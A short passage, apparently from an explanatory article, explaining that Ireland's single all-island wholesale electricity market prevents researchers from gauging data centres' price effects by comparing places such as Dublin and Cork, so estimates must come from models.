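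Researchers also can't check the result by comparing places within Ireland. The island has a single wholesale electricity market, so data centres in Dublin affect the price in Cork as much as in Dublin, and FactCheckNI notes that they may affect Northern Ireland too. American researchers can compare states and utilities, though imperfectly, but any estimate for Ireland has to come from a model.
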